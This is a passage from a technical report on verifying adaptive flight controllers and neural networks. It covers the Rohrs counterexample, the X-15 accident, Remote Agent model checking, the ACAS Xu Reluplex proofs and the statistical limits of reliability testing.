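- The sensor reading of q contains no noise or other disturbance.
- The elevator does what the controller commands, at once and without limit.

Even when every assumption holds, the error can reach zero with the wrong gains. Suppose the iced aeroplane receives a constant command and the gains settle at k₁ = 1.5 and k₂ = 0.5. The pitch rate matches the command, so adaptation stops. But the aeroplane now takes 0.67 seconds to make a change in pitch rate that the reference model makes in 0.5, and the pilot will notice the delay at the next sharp command. A steady approach gives the controller too little information to separate the two gains. Proofs that the gains converge to the right values therefore require "sufficiently rich" inputs, meaning inputs varied enough to determine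 each gain.

Elevator limits cause a different problem. If the elevator has reached the end of its travel, the error persists and the update law keeps changing the gains, although this cannot move the elevator any further. When the elevator moves off its limit, the controller may overreact.

Delay matters more as the gains rise. With k₂ = 4, the iced aeroplane in this simple model stays stable if the elevator responds up to 0.47 seconds late, but with k₂ = 20 the limit falls to 0.08 seconds. The Lyapunov proof assumes there is no delay, so it does not show these limits.

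### The counterexample of Rohrs and colleagues

In the late 1970s, theorists proved several adaptive laws stable. The proofs all assumed that designers knew the system's relative degree, which describes how sluggishly the output follows the input at high frequencies. No one knows this for a real aircraft, because structures flex and actuators lag in ways that simple models omit. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) showed that even small omissions of this kind could make the laws unstable.

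The test system looked first-order. Its main part was 2/(s + 1), where s stands for differentiation, but it also had a fast, well-damped part, 229/(s² + 30s + 229), that the controller's design ignored. The controller had to make the system follow the reference model 3/(s + 3) in simulations with different commands and disturbances.

| Command | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
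| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | No instability seen |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | Gain drifts until the system becomes unstable |
| 0 | 3.0, constant | Gain drifts until the system becomes unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second (about 2.6 cycles per second), the ignored part helps to delay the response by half a cycle, so the controller's corrections reinforce the error instead of opposing it. Even if designers keep that frequency out of the commands, they cannot prevent disturbances from containing it.

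Drift is more worrying because it happens at any frequency. The last row of the table shows why. When the command is zero, the reference model's output is also zero, so the error e equals the measured output. The update law for the feedback gain becomes dk₂/dt = γe², which is never negative, and the disturbance keeps e away from zero, so the gain keeps rising. No feedback gain is too high for the first-order model, but the full system is unstable at gains above about 17. A smaller disturbance only delays instability. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability varies inversely with the square of the disturbance, so halving the disturbance quadruples the time.

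Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence. This was fair for the laws they examined, which had no limit on the gains. The journal version of their paper (1985) appeared with a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström, because the work had provoked years of debate. Theorists responded with modifications that limit drift in the gains. A dead zone stops adaptation when the error is small enough to be noise, though this leaves some error uncorrected. Leakage pulls the gains slowly back toward their starting values, but this can discard adjustments that the aircraft still needs. Projection stops the gains at fixed boundaries.

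### The X-15 accident

The MH-96 adaptive controller flew on one of the three X-15s years before this theory existed, and it had no Lyapunov-based update law. It compared the aircraft's motion with a reference model and raised its gain until the control surfaces began a small, rapid oscillation, a sign that the system was close to instability. It then held the gain near that level, which let the aircraft respond in much the same way in thick and thin air without any air measurements.

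The controller flew 65 times from December 1961, and NASA considered it superior to the fixed-gain system for flights out of the atmosphere. Pilots rated the two about equally in most other phases. But the gain often missed its target. Electrical noise, turbulence and pilot activity could lower it, and play in the mechanical linkages could hide the oscillation and leave the gain too high. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll because the same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, and a large pitch demand had used up all their movement.

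On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the same aircraft to about 80 kilometres. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs the flight. One minute after launch, a motor in a wingtip experiment began to arc, disturbing the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Warning lights came on for the computer and instruments, and the pitch and roll dampers dropped out. Ground controllers told Adams several times that he looked good. The nose had been drifting to the right since an early manoeuvre, and he did not correct it. His main attitude display was in a rarely used mode, and he seems to have read it as if it were in its normal mode.

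He reported a spin just under four minutes after launch. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, put the loss of control at 230,000 feet, about 70 kilometres, and near Mach 5. After three turns the aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 entered a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, and drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later.

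Barshi and colleagues attribute the start of the accident to the electrical disturbance, not to the adaptive controller. They think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions appeared, but they blame the oscillation for the loads that destroyed the aircraft. NASA had reached a similar view in 1971 and had explained the mechanism behind the earlier incidents. Large, slow signals saturated the electronics and masked the small oscillation that the gain changer responded to, so the controller raised the gain when it should have lowered it.

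Adams could have disengaged the MH-96, and procedure called for him to do so when he changed to manual thruster control. Barshi and colleagues believe he forgot while under an extremely high workload. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls the accident the only fatal one involving a crewed aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

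In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the accident conditions in a detailed simulation and argued that a modern adaptive controller would have flown safely. The result is good evidence that the MH-96's method of setting gains was a weakness that later theory can avoid. It is weaker evidence about the whole flight, because a simulation tests only the failures its builders include, and the designers of 1967 had not expected a wingtip experiment to disturb the flight controls.

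### NASA's F-15 flights

NASA later used a modified F-15 to test a neural network that adapted in flight. The network added corrections to a controller that already followed a reference model, so engineers could compare the same aircraft with and without adaptation. They simulated failures in software rather than damaging the aircraft. A limiter let the network's corrections change slowly but restricted sudden jumps, and the pilot could switch back to the conventional control laws.

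In one test, engineers froze one of the two stabilators, the movable halves of the horizontal tail. This makes the aircraft roll when the pilot means only to pitch. In a 2007 NASA paper on these flights, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes reported that adaptation generally improved the pitch response in formation flying. They also reported that pilots encountered a tendency toward pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforce each other.

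A second test made the aircraft abruptly less stable in pitch. Bosworth reported in 2008 that adaptation improved the stability margins and the match to the reference model. But the network's parameters kept changing as long as the pilot kept manoeuvring, although the designers wanted them to settle. The flights were good evidence that adaptation can help a damaged aircraft, but they also showed that a smaller tracking error does not guarantee that a pilot can fly the aircraft well. A verifier needs to include pilots in the tests and find out what values the parameters reach during long periods of manoeuvring.

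### L1 adaptive control

Fast adaptation turns noise and dynamics missing from the aircraft model into rapid elevator commands. To prevent this, L1 adaptive control, which Cao and Hovakimyan introduced in the 2000s, quickly estimates how the aircraft differs from its model but passes the resulting correction through a low-pass filter, which removes rapid changes, before it reaches the elevator. Its developers claim guaranteed limits on transient errors and a delay margin that does not shrink to zero as adaptation gets faster. NASA flew the method on a small remotely piloted model of an airliner.

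Critics replied that the filter removes much of what made the controller adaptive. The pitch example shows why. Let σ stand for everything that the model gets wrong, expressed as an equivalent elevator angle, and suppose the estimator finds it instantly. With a filter of bandwidth c, the control law reduces to

u = k₁(1 + c/s) r − (c/b)(1 + 2/s) q,

where 1/s means integration over time and b now has its assumed, fixed value. No gain in this equation changes. It is a proportional-integral controller, one of the oldest kinds, which responds to the present pitch rate and to its accumulated total. Ortega and Panteley made this argument about L1 control in general, and Ioannou and colleagues (2014) also disputed its claimed advantages in stability and robustness.

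This criticism is partly good news for verifiers, because if the controller behaves almost like a fixed linear one, engineers can measure its margins by familiar methods. But they should then compare it with an ordinary proportional-integral controller, which is simpler to certify, to see what the additional software achieves. They should also test the version that will fly, because the equation above describes an ideal, while a real estimator runs at a finite speed on a computer that updates in steps.

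### What a verifier should demand

Developers should first put hard limits on the gains, in code that the update law cannot change. The pitch controller might keep k₂ between 0 and 4. Engineers can then examine every combination of permitted gains and flight conditions, instead of predicting which gains the aircraft will learn. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use projection to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics. Their proof covers only linear systems that do not change over time and in which the controller can measure every state.

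At each permitted gain, engineers should measure the stability margins, which are the additional gain, phase lag and delay that the loop can tolerate. They have to include conditions to which the gain has not adapted. Suppose k₂ has risen to 4 on the iced aeroplane, and then the ice breaks off. The elevator regains its full effect, and the tolerable delay falls from 0.47 to 0.21 seconds before the controller has adjusted its gains. If the sensors, computer and actuator together add a delay of 0.25 seconds, the aeroplane is now unstable at a gain that was safe with the ice on.

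Good stability margins at every fixed gain do not prove that the aircraft is stable while the gains change, so developers also need a limit on the rate of change. In *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky prove that their controller's responses stay bounded when commands vary slowly enough. A verifier would turn that condition into a requirement on the commands and check that the commands in a real landing meet it.

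A rate limit slows adaptation. If the gains can change by no more than 0.1 per second, k₁ needs at least 10 seconds to rise from 1 to 2 after the ice forms, more than half of the 17-second landing. The developers may decide that the controller must finish adapting before the landing begins and keep its gains fixed below 60 metres. The Lyapunov proof above also assumes an update law with no rate limit, so the developers would need a new proof or more testing.

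Transient tests should concentrate on sudden changes: ice that forms or breaks off, a jammed elevator, a sharp command after a long steady approach, and a sensor that begins to oscillate. The simulation should include the motions that the designers left out of the design model. For example, Gibson and Annaswamy ignored a hypersonic vehicle's bending when they designed its controller, then included bending, time delays and actuator limits when they evaluated it. Engineers should also run some tests for much longer than a flight, because the drift that Rohrs and colleagues found can look harmless for a long time.

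Finally, the controller needs a tested way to freeze or reset its gains. Freezing keeps the current adjustments, good or bad, while resetting clears them. If the iced aeroplane's gains jumped from 2 and 1 back to 1 and 0.5, the elevator command would instantly halve, perhaps just as the aeroplane was levelling off to land. Engineers should test both actions at the worst moments and decide which one suits each fault. The X-15 accident is a strong reason to make the action automatic, since a pilot in trouble may not remember it. Rosa, Shamma and colleagues, in *Stability Overlay for Adaptive Control Laws Applied to Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, propose a supervisory layer that uses a controller's recent history to determine whether it may stay in use. Switching to a separate backup controller is a further step.

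### Which certification gaps remain

Wilkinson and colleagues tried to fit adaptive control into the existing rules by working through every DO-178C objective for an example pitch controller. They judged this feasible for a specific system but extremely difficult for adaptive systems in general. They also proposed additional objectives for the aircraft system as a whole, because software tests alone cannot show whether adaptation is safe. For instance, after an actuator fails, there may be part of the aircraft's motion that no controller can control, so the pitch controller's developers would have to list the failures it can handle and plan another response to the rest.

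Stability margins are still a gap, though a narrower one. Gain and phase margins are standard measures for linear systems, but adaptive systems are nonlinear. According to IEEE Control Systems Society (2021), guaranteed margins for adaptive control are among the field's most recent developments. These guarantees depend on conditions like those Matsutani and colleagues set, and an authority would have to accept that a particular aircraft meets them.

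It is harder to specify and verify all correct behaviour before operation, a requirement that Bhattacharyya and colleagues identified. Behavioural bounds and gain limits meet part of this requirement because engineers can fix both in advance. But neither the FAA nor EASA yet has a general approval route for systems that learn in flight, so developers of an adaptive control law would probably have to negotiate their evidence project by project. They would first have to settle whether the authority regards a controller with two gains that change in flight as a learning system.

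## Proving limits on planners and neural networks

A planner that runs several tasks at once can go through more sequences of events than anyone could test, and a camera can supply a network with more images than anyone could collect, so testers can only sample them. Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues describe formal verification in *Verification for space robotics* as a mathematical analysis of all of a system's behaviours. In practice, the analysis covers only the behaviours included in the engineers' model. In the notation used earlier, y = f(x, θ, ω), a proof about a planner can cover every ω, such as every order in which its tasks might run. A proof about a network usually covers every input x in some region, for one fixed set of weights θ.

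### Model checking a planner

Suppose the invented cargo aeroplane also has a planner, which works out the approach path in short pieces, and an executive, which flies them. The two run as separate tasks on the same computer. When a new piece is ready, the planner adds one to a counter, sends a signal, and sleeps until the executive requests more. The executive checks the counter before it sleeps. If there is a new piece, the executive flies it and requests the next. If not, it sleeps until a signal arrives. A signal wakes a sleeping task but has no effect on one that is still awake.

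The computer can switch between the tasks at any moment, so the events can happen in three orders:

- The planner announces a piece, then the executive checks the counter. The executive sees the new piece and flies it.
- The executive checks and falls asleep, then the planner announces a piece. The signal wakes the executive.
- The executive checks and finds nothing, the planner announces a piece, and then the executive falls asleep.

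The last order causes a deadlock. The signal arrives while the executive is still awake, so it has no effect. The executive then waits for a signal the planner has already sent, while the planner waits for a request the executive will never make.

Tests can easily miss this deadlock. If an announcement falls in the short gap between checking and sleeping once in 100,000 exchanges, engineers who run 3,000 exchanges have about a 3 per cent chance of seeing it. A fleet that makes 200,000 approaches a year, with 20 exchanges on each, would deadlock about 40 times each year.

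A model checker searches for such orders systematically. Engineers first write a simplified model in which each state records each task's progress and the counter's value. From the starting state, the checker tries every step that any task could take next, stores each new state it reaches, and repeats this from those states until it finds no new ones. If it finds a state in which no task can move, it prints the steps that led there. Engineers would fix this fault by putting the check and the sleep in a critical section, a single step that no other task can interrupt.

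The number of states grows quickly. Ten tasks with 20 possible positions each have about 10 trillion combinations, and a counter with no upper limit has infinitely many states. Engineers therefore leave out detail, for example by replacing the counter with one that cycles through 0, 1 and 2. If they leave out the wrong detail, the checker can miss a real error.

### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

Remote Agent was an experimental program that planned and carried out activities on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without step-by-step commands from Earth. In April and May 1997, before launch, NASA researchers checked part of its executive with the model checker SPIN. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* how they reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model. The model covered the table in which tasks locked conditions they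 needed, such as a camera being on, so that other tasks could not change them.

The researchers checked that every task released its locks before it ended, and that the program stopped any task whose locked condition had unexpectedly failed. SPIN took no more than 20 seconds to search each version of the model, which had up to about 200,000 states. Building the model took much longer, about 12 person-weeks.

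The researchers found five errors, four of them caused by tasks running in an unexpected order. One followed the same pattern as the deadlock above. A background task checked for changes, found none, and went to sleep just after a change occurred. The researchers recommended a critical section. Remote Agent's programmers said they probably would not have found the errors without this work.

Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on 17 May 1999 and failed to shut down the ion engine on schedule the next morning. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) traces the failure to a missing critical section, which had left two of the executive's tasks deadlocked, each waiting for the other. The spacecraft was in no apparent danger, and a six-hour run later that week completed the experiment's objectives. The team had written a correction, but the project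 decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough and the deadlock seemed unlikely to recur. Team member Nicola Muscettola told the journalist McHale that about 3,000 runs on Earth had never produced the fault.

The 1997 check found the same kind of error but did not prevent this one, because programmers wrote the faulty code after the check ended. Havelund and colleagues add that they were evaluating the checking method and had neither the task nor the resources to verify the whole executive. A proof about one part of a program does not extend to similar code. When a checker finds an error of this kind, engineers should look for the same pattern elsewhere and repeat the check as programmers add code.

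After the failure, the researchers tested whether they could have found the deadlock. They obtained the source code without learning where the error was. One group picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and another modelled them and found the deadlock within a weekend. This is good evidence that model checking can confirm a suspicion quickly, but weaker evidence that it would have found an unknown error, because the researchers knew that communication between the planner and the executive had failed, and some of them recognised the pattern from 1997.

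### Bounding a small neural network

To prove a limit on a neural network's outputs, engineers specify a region of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, then use a solver to check whether any input in the region produces a forbidden output. The solver may prove that none does, find one that does (a counterexample), or fail to decide.

Consider a toy landing network that receives only the descent rate, at a height of 15 metres. Let x be the descent rate minus 3.5 metres per second, and let y be the pitch command in degrees:

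h₁ = ReLU(x + 1), h₂ = ReLU(x), y = 1 + 2h₁ − 2h₂.

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The input region is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, and outputs below 0.5 or above 4.0 degrees are forbidden.

The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the lowest and highest values each unit could take and carries these ranges forward to the output. When the output range is too wide, engineers split the input region and try again.

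| Range of x | Range of h₁ | Range of h₂ | Bounds on y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 5 | Inconclusive |
| −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 to 3 | Proved |
| 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 5 | Inconclusive |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 2 to 4 | Proved |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 2 to 4 | Proved |

The first attempt gives an upper bound of 5 degrees, although the network never commands more than 3. Reaching 5 would require h₁ to be 2 and h₂ to be 0 at the same time, but h₁ is 2 only at x = 1, and h₂ is 0 only when x is zero or less. Interval bounds don't account for both units depending on the same x. Smaller ranges of x allow fewer of these impossible combinations, so the bounds prove the limit on each of the three pieces, which together cover the whole region.

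Engineers can also split the problem into cases, according to whether each ReLU outputs zero or passes its input through. When x is positive, both units pass their inputs through, so y = 1 + 2(x + 1) − 2x = 3. When x is negative, h₂ is zero and y = 1 + 2(x + 1), which lies between 1 and 3. This network needs only two cases, but one with n undecided units can have up to 2ⁿ.

### The ACAS Xu proofs

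ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes and explored replacing it with 45 small neural networks that needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network took in five quantities, including the distance to the other aircraft, and scored five possible actions: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn, and a strong left or right turn.

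Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked an early prototype of these networks. Each had 300 ReLU units, whereas earlier specialised tools had handled only 10 to 20 units in a single hidden layer. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve sets of linear equations and inequalities. It lets the two sides of a ReLU disagree temporarily while it searches for a counterexample, then repairs them, and it splits a unit into its two cases only if the repairs keep failing. These are some of the results:

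| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never advises "clear of conflict" for an aircraft 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead and closing head-on at high speed | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| Keeps the score for "clear of conflict" under a set threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Never ranks "clear of conflict" as the worst action in similar conditions | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
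| After advising "weak left", advises only that or "clear of conflict" when vertical separation is large | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

The last violation was a real discrepancy between the network and the original table. Simulations had also shown it, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to an input could alter the advice. At two of five points, they found such a change within a distance of 0.05 and proved that none existed within 0.025. Earlier testers had run 1.5 million simulated encounters, but running more could not have ruled out an exception between the tested points.

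### What solvers can handle now

Later solvers calculate an upper and a lower bound for each unit as linear functions of the input, instead of a plain range. In the toy network, these functions would keep track of the x that h₁ and h₂ share, so much of it would cancel. If the bounds are still too loose, the solver splits cases as before, often working on many at once on a graphics processor.

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares these tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 sets of problems and reports that the tool α,β-CROWN came first. α,β-CROWN won again in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). That year's problem sets included the ACAS Xu networks, large image classifiers and a vision transformer,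 a type of network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. The time limits for all the problems in a set could total at most six hours, far less than the 110 hours Reluplex spent on a single property.

A typical image problem in the competition is to determine whether a network's answer can change when each pixel of one picture changes slightly, which is only part of what an engineer would want to know about the network. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, concluded that formal verification has serious difficulty with scale. For the cargo aeroplane's full landing network, engineers might prove that slight noise in a particular image cannot move the pitch command outside its limits, but they could not expect to prove that the network recognises every runway.

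### From a network property to a safe aircraft

Katz and colleagues proved what advice the networks would give in certain encounters, but not that aircraft following it would avoid a collision. Whether they would depends on how quickly the aircraft turn, how accurate the sensors are and what the other pilot does. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that a verified property of a model gives practical assurance only when engineers connect it to the requirements of the whole system.

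Closed-loop reachability is one way to connect a network's commands to the aircraft's motion. Engineers start with a set of possible aircraft states, bound the commands the network could give in those states, and use a model of the aircraft's motion to calculate every state it could reach a moment later. They repeat the calculation from those states and check that none of the reachable states is unsafe.

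Suppose the cargo aeroplane is at 30 metres, give or take half a metre, and engineers have shown that its descent rate will stay between 3 and 4 metres per second. After one second its height is between 25.5 and 27.5 metres, and after four seconds it is between 13.5 and 18.5. The range has grown from 1 metre to 5, and over a longer period it may become too wide to prove anything. Splitting the starting states helps, as it did with the toy network, but it multiplies the computation.

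A barrier certificate lets engineers prove that an aircraft stays safe without following it step by step. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, define it as a function of the aircraft's state that is zero or positive in every starting state and negative in every unsafe one. The function must also satisfy a condition on its rate of change that prevents it from falling below zero, so the aircraft never reaches an unsafe state.

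For example, when the cargo aeroplane abandons a landing, it must stop descending before it touches the runway. Let h be its height, v its descent rate and a the upward acceleration that the pitch command produces. The certificate

B = h − v²/(2a)

gives the height that will remain once the descent has stopped. While the aeroplane is slowing its descent, h changes at the rate −v and v changes at the rate −a, so

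dB/dt = −v + va/a = 0.

B therefore stays constant. If a is 1 metre per second squared and the aeroplane is descending at 3.5 metres per second, it needs 6.1 metres to stop descending. At a height of 7 metres, B is positive and the proof succeeds.

The proof depends on the value of a. If ice reduces the real acceleration to 0.8, the aeroplane needs 7.7 metres and hits the runway, even though the algebra is correct. Engineers can instead prove the result for a range of accelerations, such as 0.7 to 1.2, and use flight tests to check that the real aeroplane stays within that range throughout the operating domain. A wider range makes the proof more credible, but the aeroplane must then abandon landings from a greater height.

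Realistic certificates depend on many more quantities, and Henzinger and colleagues note that the computation needed to check them grows exponentially with the number of quantities. A simple grid with 100 values for each of six quantities has a trillion points. They propose checking, while the system operates, only the states it could reach in the next few moments. This makes the calculation manageable, but developers no longer know before flight that the certificate holds everywhere.

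### Wrong specifications and different arithmetic

A solver checks the property that engineers wrote, which may not be the one they needed. Thirty-five ACAS Xu networks violated a property by ranking "clear of conflict" as the worst action for a distant aircraft. Katz and colleagues later judged this behaviour acceptable, which meant the property had been too strict. The networks strongly favoured their previous advice, so they might continue to recommend a turn even when the other aircraft was far away.

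A property that is too weak is more dangerous than one that produces counterexamples, because the solver reports success and nobody has a reason to investigate. The limits of 0.5 and 4.0 degrees would still hold if the cargo aeroplane were lined up with a taxiway. People who know the operation therefore need to review a successful proof as carefully as a failed one, and ask which hazards the property leaves out.

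A proof can also fail to hold on the aircraft because most methods reason about exact numbers, while computers round. Reluplex itself used rounded arithmetic to save time. It checked the accumulated error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct results. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that fell outside the stated limits by up to a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. In 2026 the organisers required inputs to meet the limits exactly, and counted a counterexample as a definite refutation only if its output did too.

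Aircraft developers can leave a margin for rounding error. They might prove that the network, computed without rounding, never commands more than 3.9 degrees, then show that rounding on the aircraft's computer changes the command by less than 0.1 degrees. Together, these results establish the limit of 4.0 degrees. The developers would have to calculate the rounding error for the converted network that will fly, not the version on the training machine.

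### Camera images

Input regions for images are hard to specify. A range of descent rates is easy to state, but no formula describes every image of a wet runway at dusk. Engineers can take one such image and let the brightness of each pixel vary by 2 per cent, but a proof over that region gives little assurance about a slightly different view. If the aeroplane moves a few centimetres, the edge of a white runway marking may shift by one pixel, changing the pixels it crosses from nearly black to nearly white. *Science of Safe AI* also notes that real disturbances come from rain, fog and changes to the scene, which per-pixel limits describe poorly.

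Zheng and colleagues recommend an explicit boundary between perception and the rest of the system. In the cargo aeroplane, one network could estimate the runway's position and a smaller one could turn the estimate into commands. Engineers might then prove that the aeroplane touches down within 5 metres of the centreline whenever the estimate is within 1 metre of the truth. They would still need tests to show how often the estimate is that accurate. If the estimate is off by more than 1 metre on 1 landing in 20,000, and each such error could cause a hazardous landing, perception alone would use half of the landing function's allowance of 1 failure in 10,000.

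This gives testers a precise error to measure, which is better than testing the whole network for vaguely good behaviour. But developers have to give up a single network that goes directly from images to commands, which may fly better because it can use details the position estimate leaves out.

### What happens to a proof after retraining

A proof about a network applies only to the weights used in it. If retraining the toy network changes its last weight from −2 to −0.8, the command at x = 1 becomes 1 + 4 − 0.8 = 4.2 degrees, which is above the limit. Even a much smaller change would require a new proof, because the old one doesn't show that the change is harmless.

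Developers can rerun the proof automatically if the network's layout and the property stay the same. Each month, a program could load the new weights, run the solver and block the update if the solver finds a counterexample. Engineers could add the counterexample to the training data and retrain the network, but they would need to repeat the whole proof because retraining can introduce new errors. If the operating domain or the aeroplane had changed, they would also have to revise the property before rerunning the proof.

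An automatic rerun may not finish. The 45 ACAS Xu networks had the same size and structure, yet Reluplex proved one property for 41 of them and timed out on the other four. The cargo aeroplane's April network could therefore be much harder to verify than the March one, even if it performs just as well. The developers need to decide in advance what happens after a timeout, and the safest rule is to keep the March version in service.

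Developers can instead prove a bound for a whole family of networks. Let the toy network's output be y = 1 + w₁h₁ − w₂h₂, where w₁ may be anything from 1.9 to 2.1 and w₂ anything from 1.8 to 2.2. When x is negative, y = 1 + w₁(x + 1), which lies between 1 and 3.1. When x is positive, y = 1 + w₁ + (w₁ − w₂)x, which lies between 2.6 and 3.4. Every network in the family stays within the limits, so developers only have to check that the new weights are in the permitted ranges. The same proof would cover online learning if separate, fixed code kept the weights within those ranges.

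With millions of weights, however, small uncertainties build up from layer to layer until the bounds are too loose to use. Developers could narrow the ranges, but the network would have little room to learn. Freezing most of the network and letting only the last few weights change is more practical. A limiter on the output guarantees a pitch command between 0.5 and 4.0 degrees whatever the weights are, but it does not ensure that the command is the right one within that range.

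## Testing when results do not repeat

Engineers can prove that the invented cargo aeroplane's pitch command stays within its limits, but they need tests to learn how often the landing network lands well. One good landing is weak evidence that the next will be good, so testers run many landings and estimate how often the network fails. All figures for the aeroplane and its tests are again invented.

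### From passes to a failure probability

Suppose each landing fails with the same unknown probability p, however the other landings turn out. The chance that n landings all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see n successes and no failures can rule out any value of p that would have made this result very unlikely. For a confidence level C, they need

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C, which gives n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

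At 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives these results:

| Failure probability to rule out | Successes needed, with no failures | Time for the invented fleet to make that many landings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent or more | 59 | Under 3 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 or more | 2,995 | 5 to 6 days |
| 1 in 10,000 or more | About 30,000 | 55 days |
| 1 in 10 million or more | About 30 million | 150 years |

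When p is small, n is roughly 3/p, so a target ten times stricter needs ten times as many landings. Testing can feasibly verify the landing function's own allowance of 1 failure in 10,000, but not the target of 1 in 10 million for uncontained hazardous landings.

Here, "95 per cent confidence" means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, testers would have at most a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the function is good enough, because that probability also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand.

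A failure lengthens the test but need not end it. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 47,000 landings if one fails and 63,000 if two do. They should set the number of landings and permitted failures in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good overstates the confidence.

A good function can also fail the test. If the landing function's true failure rate is one in 100,000 landings, ten times better than required, it still has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 30,000 landings. Developers who want to pass must therefore aim for a failure rate well below the limit.

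### What the calculation assumes

The formula treats every landing as an independent trial. Suppose testers replay 1,000 weather recordings 30 times each, with slightly different sensor noise. If the network handles each recording either well every time or badly every time, the 30,000 runs provide only as much evidence as 1,000 independent runs. Testers could then show a failure rate below about 1 in 330, not 1 in 10,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models this dependence by treating the probability of a failure after another failure as a separate unknown. The assessor also has to state how confident she is that the runs depend on each other.

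As with a generalisation bound, the test landings must also have the same mix of conditions as landings in service, or testers must correct for the difference.

Finally, the software must stay the same throughout testing. The fleet makes about 16,700 landings a month, and engineers replace the network before it completes the 30,000 it needs, so the evidence falls short unless they can justify carrying it over from one version to the next. Software that learns in flight is even harder to test because its failure probability can change from one minute to another. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testers would then have to estimate the probability at each time of interest, which takes even more testing.

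### Why testing alone cannot show ultra-high reliability

In their 1993 argument, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a 1 in a billion probability of failing during a 10-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait 114 years for a single failure, and they can rarely afford more than ten copies.

Fixing faults during the test does not shorten it enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experimental program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six faults. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required level, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

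Engineers also cannot easily avoid the problem by running several programs and taking a vote. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if different programmers made similar mistakes, the two might fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could then run the system for 100 years and probably see no joint failure. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

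Butler and Finelli allowed one exception. If a program runs only once a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing could produce the same level of evidence in 1.3 years. This does not help with flight control software, which runs at least ten times a second.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route, which starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with test results. For an assessor who starts with no useful knowledge of the rate and sees t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

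t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half. After 30,000 perfect landings, the assessor should therefore expect an even chance of a failure within the next 30,000, which the invented fleet would complete in under two months. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, she would first need to see a billion hours of perfect operation.

Civil aviation guidance of the time set no numerical limit on software errors, because its drafters did not trust the available ways to estimate them. Littlewood and Strigini objected that authorities still required a very low failure probability but accepted evidence of good practice, which could not demonstrate a probability that low.

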